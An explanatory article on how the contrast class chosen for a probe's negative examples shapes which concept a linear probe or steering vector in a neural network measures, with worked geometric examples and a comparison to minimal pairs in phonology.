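# How the choice of contrast class decides which concept a probe measures

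## What a probe is and what it is compared with

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal state of a neural network, usually to find out whether the network represents some concept. Training requires a positive set, which contains examples of the concept, and a contrast class (or negative set), which contains the inputs that the probe learns to distinguish from those examples. Researchers normally name the probe after the positive set alone, although what it measures depends on both sets.

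Two probes can be trained on the same few hundred sentences about cats, one to tell them from sentences about dogs and the other to tell them from sentences about random nouns, such as bridges, invoices and rain. Either could be called a "cat probe", but they can classify the same new sentence differently without either being in error. The cat-versus-dog probe puts a sentence about a lion on the cat side and a sentence about a puppy on the dog side. It gives little weight to being an animal, furry or a pet, because those properties don't distinguish cats from dogs. The second probe gives them a lot of weight, because they do distinguish cats from bridges and invoices. It therefore classifies the puppy sentence as cat too, and may well score it higher than the lion sentence.

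### Activations, directions and scores

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation. Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta that Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues probed in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. At each layer, a language model computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers have to choose which token's activation to use. Most studies use the last token's activation, which can carry information about everything before it, or the average over all tokens.

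A linear probe is a direction *w* in that space. An input with activation *h* gets the score *w* · *h*, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Geometrically, this projects the point onto the direction. Turning the score into a yes or no requires a threshold. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) writes it as an added constant *b*, so the concept counts as present when *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero. Abdelwahab and colleagues convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.5. In both cases, the same two training sets determine the cut-off. A value of 0.5 means only that the input falls on the boundary between these positives and these negatives, not that the concept is half present.

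The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well scores separate two sets. It is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC needs no threshold, but it depends on which negatives are used. A cat probe could reach 0.99 against random nouns and still fail to separate cats from dogs.

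Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found that directions from two halves of the same set of sentence pairs had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of eight models. Changing the layer had a far larger effect. Over 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers in which a concept takes shape had an average cosine of 0.285. So a low cosine between two probes is evidence about their contrast classes only if both probes come from the same layer.

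### Two ways to get a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means:

*w* = (average activation of the positive set) − (average activation of the contrast class)

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that this subtraction keeps every property that differs systematically between the two sets and mixes them all into one direction. They study correct and incorrect computer programs. If the correct programs tend to be compact and the incorrect ones tend to use long loops, the "correctness" direction will include program style as well as correctness.

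The other common method is logistic regression. It fits *w* and *b* so that σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) is close to 1 for positives and close to 0 for negatives, where σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It minimises the average of −log σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) over the positives plus the average of −log(1 − σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)) over the negatives, so a confident wrong answer adds a lot to the total. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained linear classifiers of this general kind on image models. They called the resulting direction, which is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, a concept activation vector (CAV).

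A difference in means and a classifier can give different directions from the same data, because a classifier also accounts for spread. Suppose the positive sentences are slightly longer on average, but length varies enormously within both sets. The difference in means includes the whole gap in length, while a classifier gives length little weight because it separates the sets poorly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, express this as a formula. The direction that best separates the sets is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the spread (covariance) within the two sets. Logistic regression finds the same direction if both sets form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. The contrast class therefore affects a difference in means only through its average, but it affects a classifier through its spread as well.

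Real data sets rarely fit that description, mostly because they are small. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic regression on 50 images with a concept and 50 without, in a layer with far more than 100 dimensions. For all 148 concepts they tried, the probe classified every training image correctly. When the classes are this easy to separate, many boundaries separate the training images equally well, and the one a researcher gets depends partly on the software used to find it.

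### Reading, testing and steering

Researchers put these directions to three uses, one of which is reading. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran a probe for ambition over a story word by word, and its output rose above 0.5 where a new phrase implied ambition and fell again afterwards. They intend such probes for monitoring, as a detector that needs little compute and runs while a model works.

Kim and colleagues instead tested whether a network *uses* a concept. Their test moves the activation of a zebra photograph a tiny step along the "striped" vector and checks whether the network's score for "zebra" goes up. The result is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. Because training on two random sets of images also produces a CAV, they retrained each vector many times, typically 500, with fresh random negatives, and kept only the concepts whose results stayed consistently away from 50%.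 This precaution matters because, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports, results can shift from run to run just because the random images change. Retraining protects against an unlucky draw from one kind of contrast class, but it doesn't show what result another kind would have given.

The last use is steering, which means adding a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed a steering vector for backtracking, which is dropping one line of reasoning and trying another. Adding the vector to small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced more backtracking, and subtracting it produced less.

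A direction that steers a model well may be mediocre at detecting the concept, and the reverse. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment by building a graded series of directions from Σ⁻¹Δμ to the plain difference in means, Δμ, and comparing them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection.

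### Kinds of contrast class

The term "contrast class" comes from the philosophy of explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen used it for the unstated alternatives in a why-question. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "rather than some other fruit" or "rather than hand it back to Eve", and "because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen credited the point to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson that circulated in 1974.

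Probes have the same unspoken half. The table takes one positive set, messages from happy people, and varies what stands against it.

| Contrast class | Negatives for "happy" | Question behind the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any text at all | How does happy writing differ from writing in general? |
| Sibling | Proud or excited messages | What separates happiness from other pleasant feelings? |
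| Opposite | Sad messages | Is the mood good or bad? |
| Absence | Comparable messages with no happiness in them | Is happiness there or not? |
| Minimal pair | The same message with one thing changed | What does that one change do to the activation? |
| Average of everything | The mean over the whole data set | How does happy text depart from what is typical here? |

CAVs originally used a random contrast, such as striped objects against random photographs. Language-model studies use a similar contrast for single words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a model's activation for the prompt "Tell me about" plus a word, and subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other random words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does the same with a fixed baseline of 100 unrelated common nouns. The subtraction removes what the prompts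 share and leaves whatever distinguishes the word from a typical noun, including its broad category.

A sibling contrast compares a concept with others in the same category, which also removes what the category has in common. Kim and colleagues noticed that vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to overlap, and proposed a "relative" CAV that compares stripes with dots and mesh instead of with random pictures. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares answers within a family of prompts, such as geography questions. The direction is the average activation for prompts with the target answer minus the average for prompts in that family with other answers.

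Opposite and absence contrasts are easy to confuse, and the usual statistics don't reveal the confusion. For an opposite contrast, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic. For an absence contrast, Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write two sentences to one template. In one, a man announces his aim of a million followers; in the other, a woman merely needs her followers to see something. Henry meant to use absence contrasts throughout, with 250 sentence pairs for nearly every concept. Human raters then checked a sample and found that for three of the 17 concepts (moral valence, causation and deception), many negatives showed the opposite. The "absent" sentences for moral valence were morally bad, not morally neutral. The directions for these three concepts were still stable,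 and the positive and negative sentences separated cleanly. Henry describes the directions as capturing a "pole axis" and not a "concept-presence axis". A sentence about cruelty belongs at the bottom of a pole axis for moral valence but near the top of a concept-presence axis, and accuracy on the original pairs could not have shown which axis the probe had found.

Minimal pairs, which linguists used long before anyone probed a network, differ as little as possible. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) builds a gender direction from pairs of sentences in which, for example, a doctor says that she or he will call back, and it varies the sentence structure from pair to pair so that no single pattern dominates. The example also shows that the table combines two decisions: what the negatives contain (nothing in particular, a sibling, an opposite, an absence) and how closely they match the positives in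 everything else. "She" against "he" is an opposite contrast with very tight matching.

Subtracting the mean of the whole data set from the mean of the positives still involves a choice of contrast class, which is the rest of the data set. If a fraction *p* of the data set is positive, the result is (1 − *p*) times the difference between the mean of the positives and the mean of the rest, which has the same direction but is shorter. Venhoff and colleagues used this method for their backtracking vector and describe it as a common heuristic when matched counterexamples are unavailable. Their contrast class was other reasoning about puzzles and problems, and a collection of news articles would have been a different baseline.

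### Three views of what a direction means

Researchers agree that a probe's direction changes with the contrast class, but they hold at least three positions on what to conclude from this.

On what might be called the relational view, a direction has meaning only relative to a contrast. "The cat direction" is then incomplete, like "taller" without a "than". Nicolson and colleagues provide some support from a skin-cancer application, where the choice of negatives substantially affected what a CAV meant. The relational view does not make probing arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes a parallel point about why-questions. A contrast class can simply specify more exactly what needs explaining, which is compatible even with theories that otherwise leave no room for human interests.

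According to the recovery view, the model has a direction for the concept whether or not anyone measures it, and a well-designed contrast finds it. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises theoretical work along these lines. That work began with two-sided concepts such as male and female, using word pairs like "king" and "queen", and later covered concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. If the view is right, good contrasts of different kinds should converge on one direction, and cleaner contrasts should give better probes. Ribeiro and colleagues found a counterexample to the second prediction. They built pairs of programs that differed only in the fault that made one fail, and the resulting direction was no better at picking out correct programs.

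The proxy view, the most pessimistic, holds that a contrast often picks up something other than any named concept, such as the most prominent feature in the data or the probability the model itself gives to an answer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe for, say, horses, collected horse-free images that it misclassified as horses, and used those images as the positive set for a replacement probe, whose training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, the replacement probes recognised the real thing with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The ordinary and replacement directions had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sink and toilet, which share a setting. Some of that similarity is built in, because the replacement's positive examples were selected using the ordinary probe. Even so, a probe can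 reach high accuracy without picking up the concept itself. The same problem can arise in language models, where it is harder to see. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes, trained on true and false statements, may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

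## The geometry: why a new comparison set gives a new direction

A difference in means is one average minus another, so whatever the two averages have in common cancels. To see which properties cancel, treat an activation as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed direction *v* in activation space, and an input contains some amount *a* of it. A set's average activation is then the same sum with average amounts, and subtracting one average from the other gives

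*w* = the sum over all features of (average *a* in the positives − average *a* in the negatives) × *v*

If a feature is equally strong on average in both sets, its bracket is zero and it contributes nothing to *w*. When researchers compare cats with dogs, "animal" cancels, and so do features nobody had in mind, such as the language of the sentences or the wording of the prompt.

Now suppose a researcher keeps the positives, whose average is P, and replaces a contrast class with average N₁ by one with average N₂. The direction changes by

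(P − N₂) − (P − N₁) = N₁ − N₂

The positives also cancel, so how far the direction moves, and which way, depends only on how the two contrast classes differ. Replacing dogs with random nouns as the contrast class adds the same vector to a cat probe as to a probe for horses or happiness.

### Cats, dogs and lions on four axes

Imagine a model with only four features, "animal", "household", "feline" and "canine", each on its own axis. The table gives invented positions for three animals and the average random noun, followed by their scores on three directions, each with cats as the positive set.

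| Input | Position | Cat − random: (3, 2, 1, 0) | Cat − dog: (0, 0, 1, −1) | Cat − lion: (0, 2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog | (3, 2, 0, 1) | 13 | −1 | 4 |
| Lion | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Random noun (average) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cat minus random mostly measures whether something is an animal. Of the cat's 14 points, 9 come from "animal", 4 from "household" and only 1 from "feline", so a dog scores 13, which is more than the lion. Cat minus dog gives a cat and a lion the same score. Cat minus lion measures only whether the animal lives in a house, so it doesn't distinguish a cat from a dog.

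The cat minus random direction has a cosine similarity of 0.19 with cat minus dog and 0.53 with cat minus lion. Cat minus dog and cat minus lion are orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of exactly 0, although each perfectly separates its own two training sets.

A shared feature cancels only when both classes have the same amount of it. Suppose the dog sentences mention walks and baskets a little more often, so that dogs have 2.5 of "household" instead of 2. Cats and dogs are still both household animals, but cat minus dog is now (0, −0.5, 1, −1). The cat's score falls to 0 while the lion's stays at 1, so this direction ranks the lion as more cat-like than the cat.

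### Mixed and shared contrast classes

Researchers often mix several kinds of negative. If a fraction *q* of the negatives are dogs and the rest are random nouns, the negative average is the same mixture of the two averages, so

*w* = *q* × (cat − dog) + (1 − *q*) × (cat − random)

When half the negatives are dogs and half are random nouns, *w* is (1.5, 1, 1, −0.5), the average of the two differences. It points much closer to cat minus random (cosine 0.94) than to cat minus dog (0.50), because cat minus random is the longer vector. The cat scores 7.5, and the dog still scores higher than the lion, 6 to 5.5. The lion outscores the dog only when dogs make up more than 60% of the negatives, and a dog scores below a random noun only when they make up more than about 93%. Adding a few hard negatives to a large random set therefore changes a difference in means very little.

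Comparing several concepts with one shared negative set has a different effect. The farther away the negatives are, the more alike the probes look, whatever the concepts are. If two concepts lie a distance *d* apart and each lies a distance *L* from the negatives, the cosine between their probes is 1 − *d*²/2*L*². In the example, *d*² is 2 and *L*² is 14, so cat minus random and dog minus random have a cosine of 0.93.

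Shared negatives can even make unrelated concepts look similar. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, and every shared negative has an extra feature that neither positive set has, such as a watermark or a different sentence style. If that feature is as large as *L*, the cosine between the two probe directions rises from 0 to 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues encountered the shared-negative effect with skin lesions. One check is to subtract one probe direction from the other, which removes the shared negatives: (cat − random) − (dog − random) is cat − dog.

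### How the fitting method changes the dependence

The direction that best separates two classes, Σ⁻¹Δμ, depends on the spread of the features as well as their averages. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes this direction from the data. When features vary independently, LDA divides the difference between the class averages on each feature by that feature's variance.

Suppose the random nouns vary a lot in whether they are animals or household things, but hardly at all in felineness, so that the variances within the sets are 9 for "animal", 4 for "household" and ¼ for "feline". Dividing each component of cat minus random by its variance changes it from (3, 2, 1, 0) to (0.33, 0.5, 4, 0). The scores become 6 for the cat, 5 for the lion and 2 for the dog. The lion now scores higher than the dog, even though the cats and the random nouns are the same as before.

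The two methods are the ends of a continuous range. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) analysed ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 and penalises large weights. With two sets of equal size and a heavy enough penalty, the covariance term becomes negligible and the fitted direction approaches the difference in means. They also found that the difference in means varies from sample to sample with covariance Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋, the sum of each set's covariance divided by its number of examples. A very diverse contrast class therefore makes the direction noisier, and collecting more positives doesn't reduce that part of the noise.

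Schnoor and colleagues call the distribution of negatives "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. To show the worst case, they attacked the concept test on an image classifier, changing the vector until chosen classes appeared sensitive, or insensitive, to the concept. Because the attack works on activations, it shows how far such results can move in principle, but not how far they usually move.

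Logistic regression depends on the negatives in yet another way. With the usual penalty on squared weights, the best-fitting direction satisfies

λ*w* = average of (1 − *p*) *h* over the positives − average of *p* *h* over the negatives

where *h* is an example's activation, *p* is the probability of "positive" that the probe gives it, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The constant *b* adjusts itself so that the weights on the two sides have equal totals. The result is still a difference between two averages, and shared features still cancel, but each example counts in proportion to the error that remains on it. A negative on the boundary has *p* = 0.5. One with a score of −5 has *p* = 0.007 and counts about 75 times less.

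So dogs affect a cat probe much more than bridges do, because the probe might still misclassify dogs. In the extreme case, the probe can separate the data perfectly and has no penalty on its weights. The weights then grow without limit, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that under gradient descent the direction of the weights approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two sets. If the negatives in the cat example are dogs and random nouns, that direction is roughly (0.21, 0.14, 1, −0.93). It gives 1.9 to the cat, 1.6 to the lion and 0 to both the dog and the random noun. It is 93% cat minus dog and 7% cat minus random, and it stays the same whether dogs are half of the negatives or one in a hundred, although so few dogs barely moved the difference in means.

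### Filters and patterns

These methods give different results partly because they estimate different things. A *filter* is the set of weights that most accurately reads a concept from an activation. A *pattern* is the way the activation changes when the concept changes. The two differ when something else also affects the activations.

Suppose sentence length pushes two coordinates of an activation, A and B, up or down together, with a variance of 4, and each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 1. Cat sentences are 3 higher than dog sentences on A and no different on B, so the pattern is (3, 0). The best filter is proportional to (5, −4), because B contains information about length, and subtracting a multiple of B removes most of the effect of length from A. If the variation is normally distributed, the pattern separates cats from dogs with an AUROC of 0.83 and the filter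 with 0.94. But (5, −4) is wrong as a description of how cat sentences differ from dog sentences, because they have the same average B. A researcher who added this vector to an activation would also change what the model encodes about length.

The same can happen with named features. On the four axes above, the direction (−6, 19, 18, −20) gives a cat a score of 38 and gives dogs, lions and the average random noun 0. It detects cats perfectly in this small example, even though its weight on "animal" is negative.

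Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue for patterns. They found that classifier-based concept vectors diverge from the true concept direction because the weights pick up "distractor" signals that help to separate the two sets. Their pattern-based alternative, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference in means, followed the concept more accurately. Using bone-age X-rays, skin lesions and pictures of artificial birds, they showed that it helps both to test whether a network is sensitive to a concept and to correct networks that rely on a shortcut. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reached a similar conclusion when they trained models not to base their answers on a given concept. This required the direction along which activations change with the concept, which the difference in means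 estimates if that direction is fixed and other factors are controlled. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pictured against land or water, the difference in means worked better than the fitted probes they tried.

If the two classes also differ in other factors, the difference in means is the combined pattern of everything that differs between them, as it is for cat minus random.

Filters can detect a concept more accurately, sometimes by a wide margin. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) studied an image model that recognises individual western lowland gorillas. Nobody had trained the model to recognise sex, but probes could read sex from its activations, even for gorillas that neither the model nor the probes had seen in training. Logistic regression and a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the classes) both reached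 an AUROC of about 0.91, while the difference in means peaked at 0.77.

Noise of the kind in the sentence-length example may explain part of the gap, but the make-up of the male set probably matters too. It contains silverbacks, which are fully mature, and blackbacks, which are still maturing and easy to mistake for females. Silverbacks supply about 69% of the male images, so the male average mostly reflects silverbacks. But Nolting and colleagues found that blackbacks were over-represented by a factor of four among the training images that contribute most to the fitted direction. With the same labels, averaging in effect compared mostly silverbacks with females, while the fitted probes concentrated on the males that look most like females. No single animal was essential, since leaving one out changed the AUROC by at most 0.016.

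A direction that is good for reading a concept can also be good for steering. When Nolting and colleagues pushed activations along the fitted sex direction at moderate strength, 24% of the photographs switched from a best match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4% for random directions. They report this for fitted directions, so it is unclear whether the difference in means would have steered even better, as Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness and sentiment suggest.

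### When principal component analysis loses the concept

Some software extracts a direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. The researcher subtracts the negative from the positive in each pair and takes the top component of the differences. This fails completely when the positive prompt stays the same and only the negatives vary, which is a common design.

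Let *p* be the activation of the constant positive and *n*ᵢ that of the *i*-th negative, and let *n̄* be the average negative. Each difference is *p* − *n*ᵢ, and their average is *p* − *n̄*, which is the difference in means and therefore the concept direction the researcher wants. But PCA begins by subtracting the average from every point:

(*p* − *n*ᵢ) − (*p* − *n̄*) = *n̄* − *n*ᵢ

The positive has dropped out, so only the differences among the negatives remain. If the negatives are "kettle", "sofa", "bridge" and "invoice", the top component will probably be something like "household", and it will be the same whether the positive prompt was about cats, oceans or tax law.

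The programmer bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, found this happening in repeng, a library for building steering vectors. With "Tell me about oceans." as the fixed positive and a list of baseline words as negatives, the extracted direction had a cosine of 1.000 with the top component of the negatives alone, at every layer. The direction was also unstable, with a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.4 between versions extracted from two halves of the data, compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means. Separately, bamdad reported that the library used a randomised solver without a fixed seed, so identical inputs could give vectors with a cosine as low as 0.52 for weak concepts. Anyone comparing two contrast classes with such a tool could mistake that randomness for an effect of changing the negatives.

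The report about repeng covers only constant positives, but centring removes the average difference in any design. When the positives vary too, the concept remains after centring only to the extent that its strength differs from pair to pair, unless the order within pairs is mixed. The order is mixed in contrast-consistent search, a method for unlabelled pairs of opposite answers, because the true answer comes first in some pairs and second in others.

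### Word pairs and the meaning of an angle

The four axes in the cat example were an assumption. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start instead from how a language model chooses its next word. The linear representation hypothesis of their title is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. At the last step, a model has an activation *h* for the text so far and a fixed vector *g* for each word in its vocabulary, called the word's unembedding. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(*h* · *g*). For two words, the constant of proportionality cancels:

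log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · (*g*(queen) − *g*(king))

The difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king" is already a linear probe, which measures exactly how much higher the model scores "queen" than "king". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, such as being royal, English and singular.

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor that can change while everything else stays the same. Counterfactual pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" define the concept of male versus female. The concept has a linear representation if the differences for all such pairs point the same way. Park and colleagues prove that this common direction then predicts the choice within every pair, up to a scale factor for each pair. They call it an ideal probe in one respect, because it leaves out concepts that are merely correlated with the target. If French text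 were disproportionately about men, a probe trained on ordinary text could absorb some "French" into its "male" direction.

Later work has focused on the limits of this definition. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no specific word pair, and that one pair can represent several concepts at once. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out, they are also playing cards. Separating sex from card rank requires varied pairs, such as "man" and "woman", which differ in sex but not in card rank. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the approach doesn't extend naturally to features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious counterpart.

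Park and colleagues also point out a problem with every cosine in this field. If all the word vectors are transformed with an invertible matrix and the activations with the compensating transformation, every next-word probability stays the same. Training affects the vectors only through those probabilities, so nothing in training selects one version over another, even though the angles differ between versions. In the cat example, stretching the "feline" and "canine" axes by a factor of five lowers the cosine between cat minus random and dog minus random from 0.93 to 0.34, without changing the information present.

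Their solution is a "causal inner product", which measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as language and sex, are perpendicular. To estimate one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and they rescale the space by the inverse covariance of the word vectors, which is called whitening. Requiring perpendicularity still leaves one free number per dimension, and they say they have no principle for fixing those numbers, so they make the simplest choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The argument about transformations strictly applies only to the final layer, and most probes read earlier ones, but it is still a good reason to compare two probes by how they rank new inputs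 as well as by their cosine.

### "Animal", "mammal" and "cat versus dog"

Word pairs suit concepts with two opposing sides, but "animal" has no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the account by distinguishing a *feature*, such as being an animal or not, from a *contrast*, such as mammal versus bird. These closely match absence and sibling contrasts, respectively.

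They define the direction for "animal" by its effect when added to an activation. It should raise the probability that the next word is an animal without changing the relative probability of a mammal and a bird, or of a dog and a cat, since otherwise the direction would mix "animal" with something narrower. Adding the direction changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" in proportion to its dot product with *g*(dog) − *g*(cat), so that dot product has to be zero. "Dog" and "cat" therefore have the same score on the "animal" direction, as do all other animal words, and every non-animal word scores 0 once the origin is in the right place.

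The common score supplies a natural length, which turns the direction into a vector that one can add and subtract. Park and colleagues then prove the following:

- A contrast is the difference between two feature vectors. "Cat versus dog" is the "cat" vector minus the "dog" vector.
- A contrast within a category is perpendicular to the category, so "bird minus mammal" is perpendicular to "animal".
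- A narrower concept is the broader one plus a perpendicular addition. "Mammal" is the "animal" vector plus a part that distinguishes mammals.

The cat example has the same structure. Subtracting the dog vector from the cat vector removes the "animal" component, but measuring cat against things in general keeps it. On this account, that component is part of the "cat" feature rather than contamination. Measuring against things in general still involves a contrast class, because in practice Park and colleagues place the origin at the average of the whole vocabulary. So "is an animal" means "differs from the average word in the way animal words do".

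The theorems require exact linear representations. Park and colleagues consider these unlikely to arise in training, so they expect the relations to hold only approximately. The theorems apply to the final layer and its word vectors, after whitening. To test them, the researchers took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They used a variant of LDA to estimate a vector for each category in the small language model Gemma-2B. For most noun categories, words held out from the estimation scored close to the predicted value and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, so that words no longer matched their meanings, this pattern disappeared.

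*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what the perpendicular vectors show. In its ablations, the published code produced the same right angles for categories of random objects, such as one containing toasters, penguins and submarines. "Joy" and "sadness" also came out roughly perpendicular, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. The animal categories were still roughly perpendicular when the word vectors were random numbers from an untrained model. Whitening makes word vectors as close to perpendicular to one another as possible. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, the vectors become exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy then satisfies the theorems. Gemma-2B has far more words than dimensions, but random directions in its 2,048-dimensional space are still nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically within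 about 0.02 of zero.

This is a serious objection to using the right angles as evidence, but it weakens the result on held-out words less. A vector estimated from some animal words can identify other animal words only if the model's word vectors group animals together, and the shuffled vectors failed this held-out test.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the search for hierarchies beyond the final layer and single-token words. They fitted linear maps from an item to its parent, such as Osaka to Japan, with a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each of five domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting directions picked the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the domain, compared with 29% to 47% for averaging the activations of a parent's children. To change the model's answer about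 where Paris is, they subtracted the "part of France" direction and added "part of Germany", which is a sibling contrast made from two feature vectors. Such edits made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases. The information occupied about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, and these were mostly different for each domain, which makes a single universal "more specific than" direction unlikely.

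### Hierarchy from word counts

A model may have this geometry for a simpler reason than the one Park and colleagues give. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive it from how often words appear near each other. They start from a pattern they checked on text, that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often, after adjusting for how common each word is. This tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy.

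A case with four words shows how geometry follows. Let cat and lion be siblings, let dog and wolf be siblings, and give each word a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling and 0.2 to the other two. Word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, in effect takes the main axes (eigenvectors) of such a table of similarities and uses them as coordinates. Here the axes and their strengths (eigenvalues) are:

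- All four words together: 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9
- Cat and lion against dog and wolf: 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1
- Cat against lion: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- Dog against wolf: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The broad split is stronger than the narrow ones only because siblings occur together more than cousins do. The axes are contrasts, and they are perpendicular because equal similarities cancel. Cat and lion are equally similar to dog, so dog has no influence on the axis that separates cat from lion. Nava and Wyart prove more generally that in regular trees, the strongest axes separate the broadest branches and weaker ones make progressively finer splits. They find the predicted order in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet, and the same pattern in the word vectors of Gemma 2B.

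They accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but dispute that it has to come from exactly perpendicular concept directions with a special function in the model. Word statistics produce exact right angles only in a perfectly symmetrical tree. Real counts are noisy, and noise mixes splits of similar strength, so we should expect only approximate right angles. Word2vec matters to the argument because it shows the same structure without any layers of processing in which a concept could serve a function.

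The account also gives some support to the proportions in the cat example. The squared distance between two word vectors is 2 × (1 − similarity), which is 1.0 for cat and lion and 1.6 for cat and wolf. Less related negatives give longer difference vectors, so they should tend to dominate a mixed contrast class in real word vectors too.

### What the algebra leaves open

These derivations cannot show which features a particular model has. The cat example uses four axes that someone chose, but a real layer has thousands of unnamed coordinates, and the same points can be described in many ways. Cat minus dog came out as (0, 0, 1, −1), which reads as "more feline, less canine". A model with a single scale from dogs to cats, and no separate features for felines and canines, would give each input in the table the same score on that direction as the four-axis example does. A model whose scale tracked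 meowing and barking would also match those scores, but it would give a different score to a sentence about a silent cat.

Treating a representation as a sum of features is an assumption. A model might represent "household" differently for cats than for dogs, for example because cats stay indoors and dogs go out for walks. The two versions then don't cancel in the subtraction, and the direction includes a remainder that a list of shared properties wouldn't predict. Finding out whether a pair of sets leaves such a remainder, and how large it is, requires measurements on the model.

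## Minimal pairs and control tasks in linguistics

Phonologists, who study the sound systems of languages, find out which differences in sound matter by changing one sound at a time. "Pat" and "bat" are a minimal pair because they differ only in their first sound and mean different things. English speakers therefore need the difference between p and b to tell words apart. They also release a puff of air after the p in "pin" but not after the p in "spin", yet no two English words differ only in that puff. In Hindi, the same puff distinguishes *pal* (moment) from *phal* (fruit).

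A minimal pair doesn't show what its two sounds have in common. Speakers make both p and b by closing their lips and stopping the air, but these shared properties cancel in the comparison, just as "animal" cancels when researchers subtract dogs from cats. The two sounds can also differ in more than one way. At the start of an English word, p comes with a puff of air and b doesn't, and the vocal cords usually begin to vibrate sooner for b. The pair shows that listeners can tell the words apart, but not which of these cues they use.

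### Trubetzkoy's three kinds of opposition

The Russian linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy classified differences between speech sounds in *Principles of Phonology* (1939). In a privative opposition, one sound has a property that the other lacks. For example, the vocal cords vibrate for z but not for s. In a gradual opposition, the sounds have different amounts of one property, as in "bit", "bet" and "bat", where the tongue gets lower with each vowel. In an equipollent opposition, each sound has a property that the other lacks, as with p, which is made with the lips, and t, which is made with the tongue.

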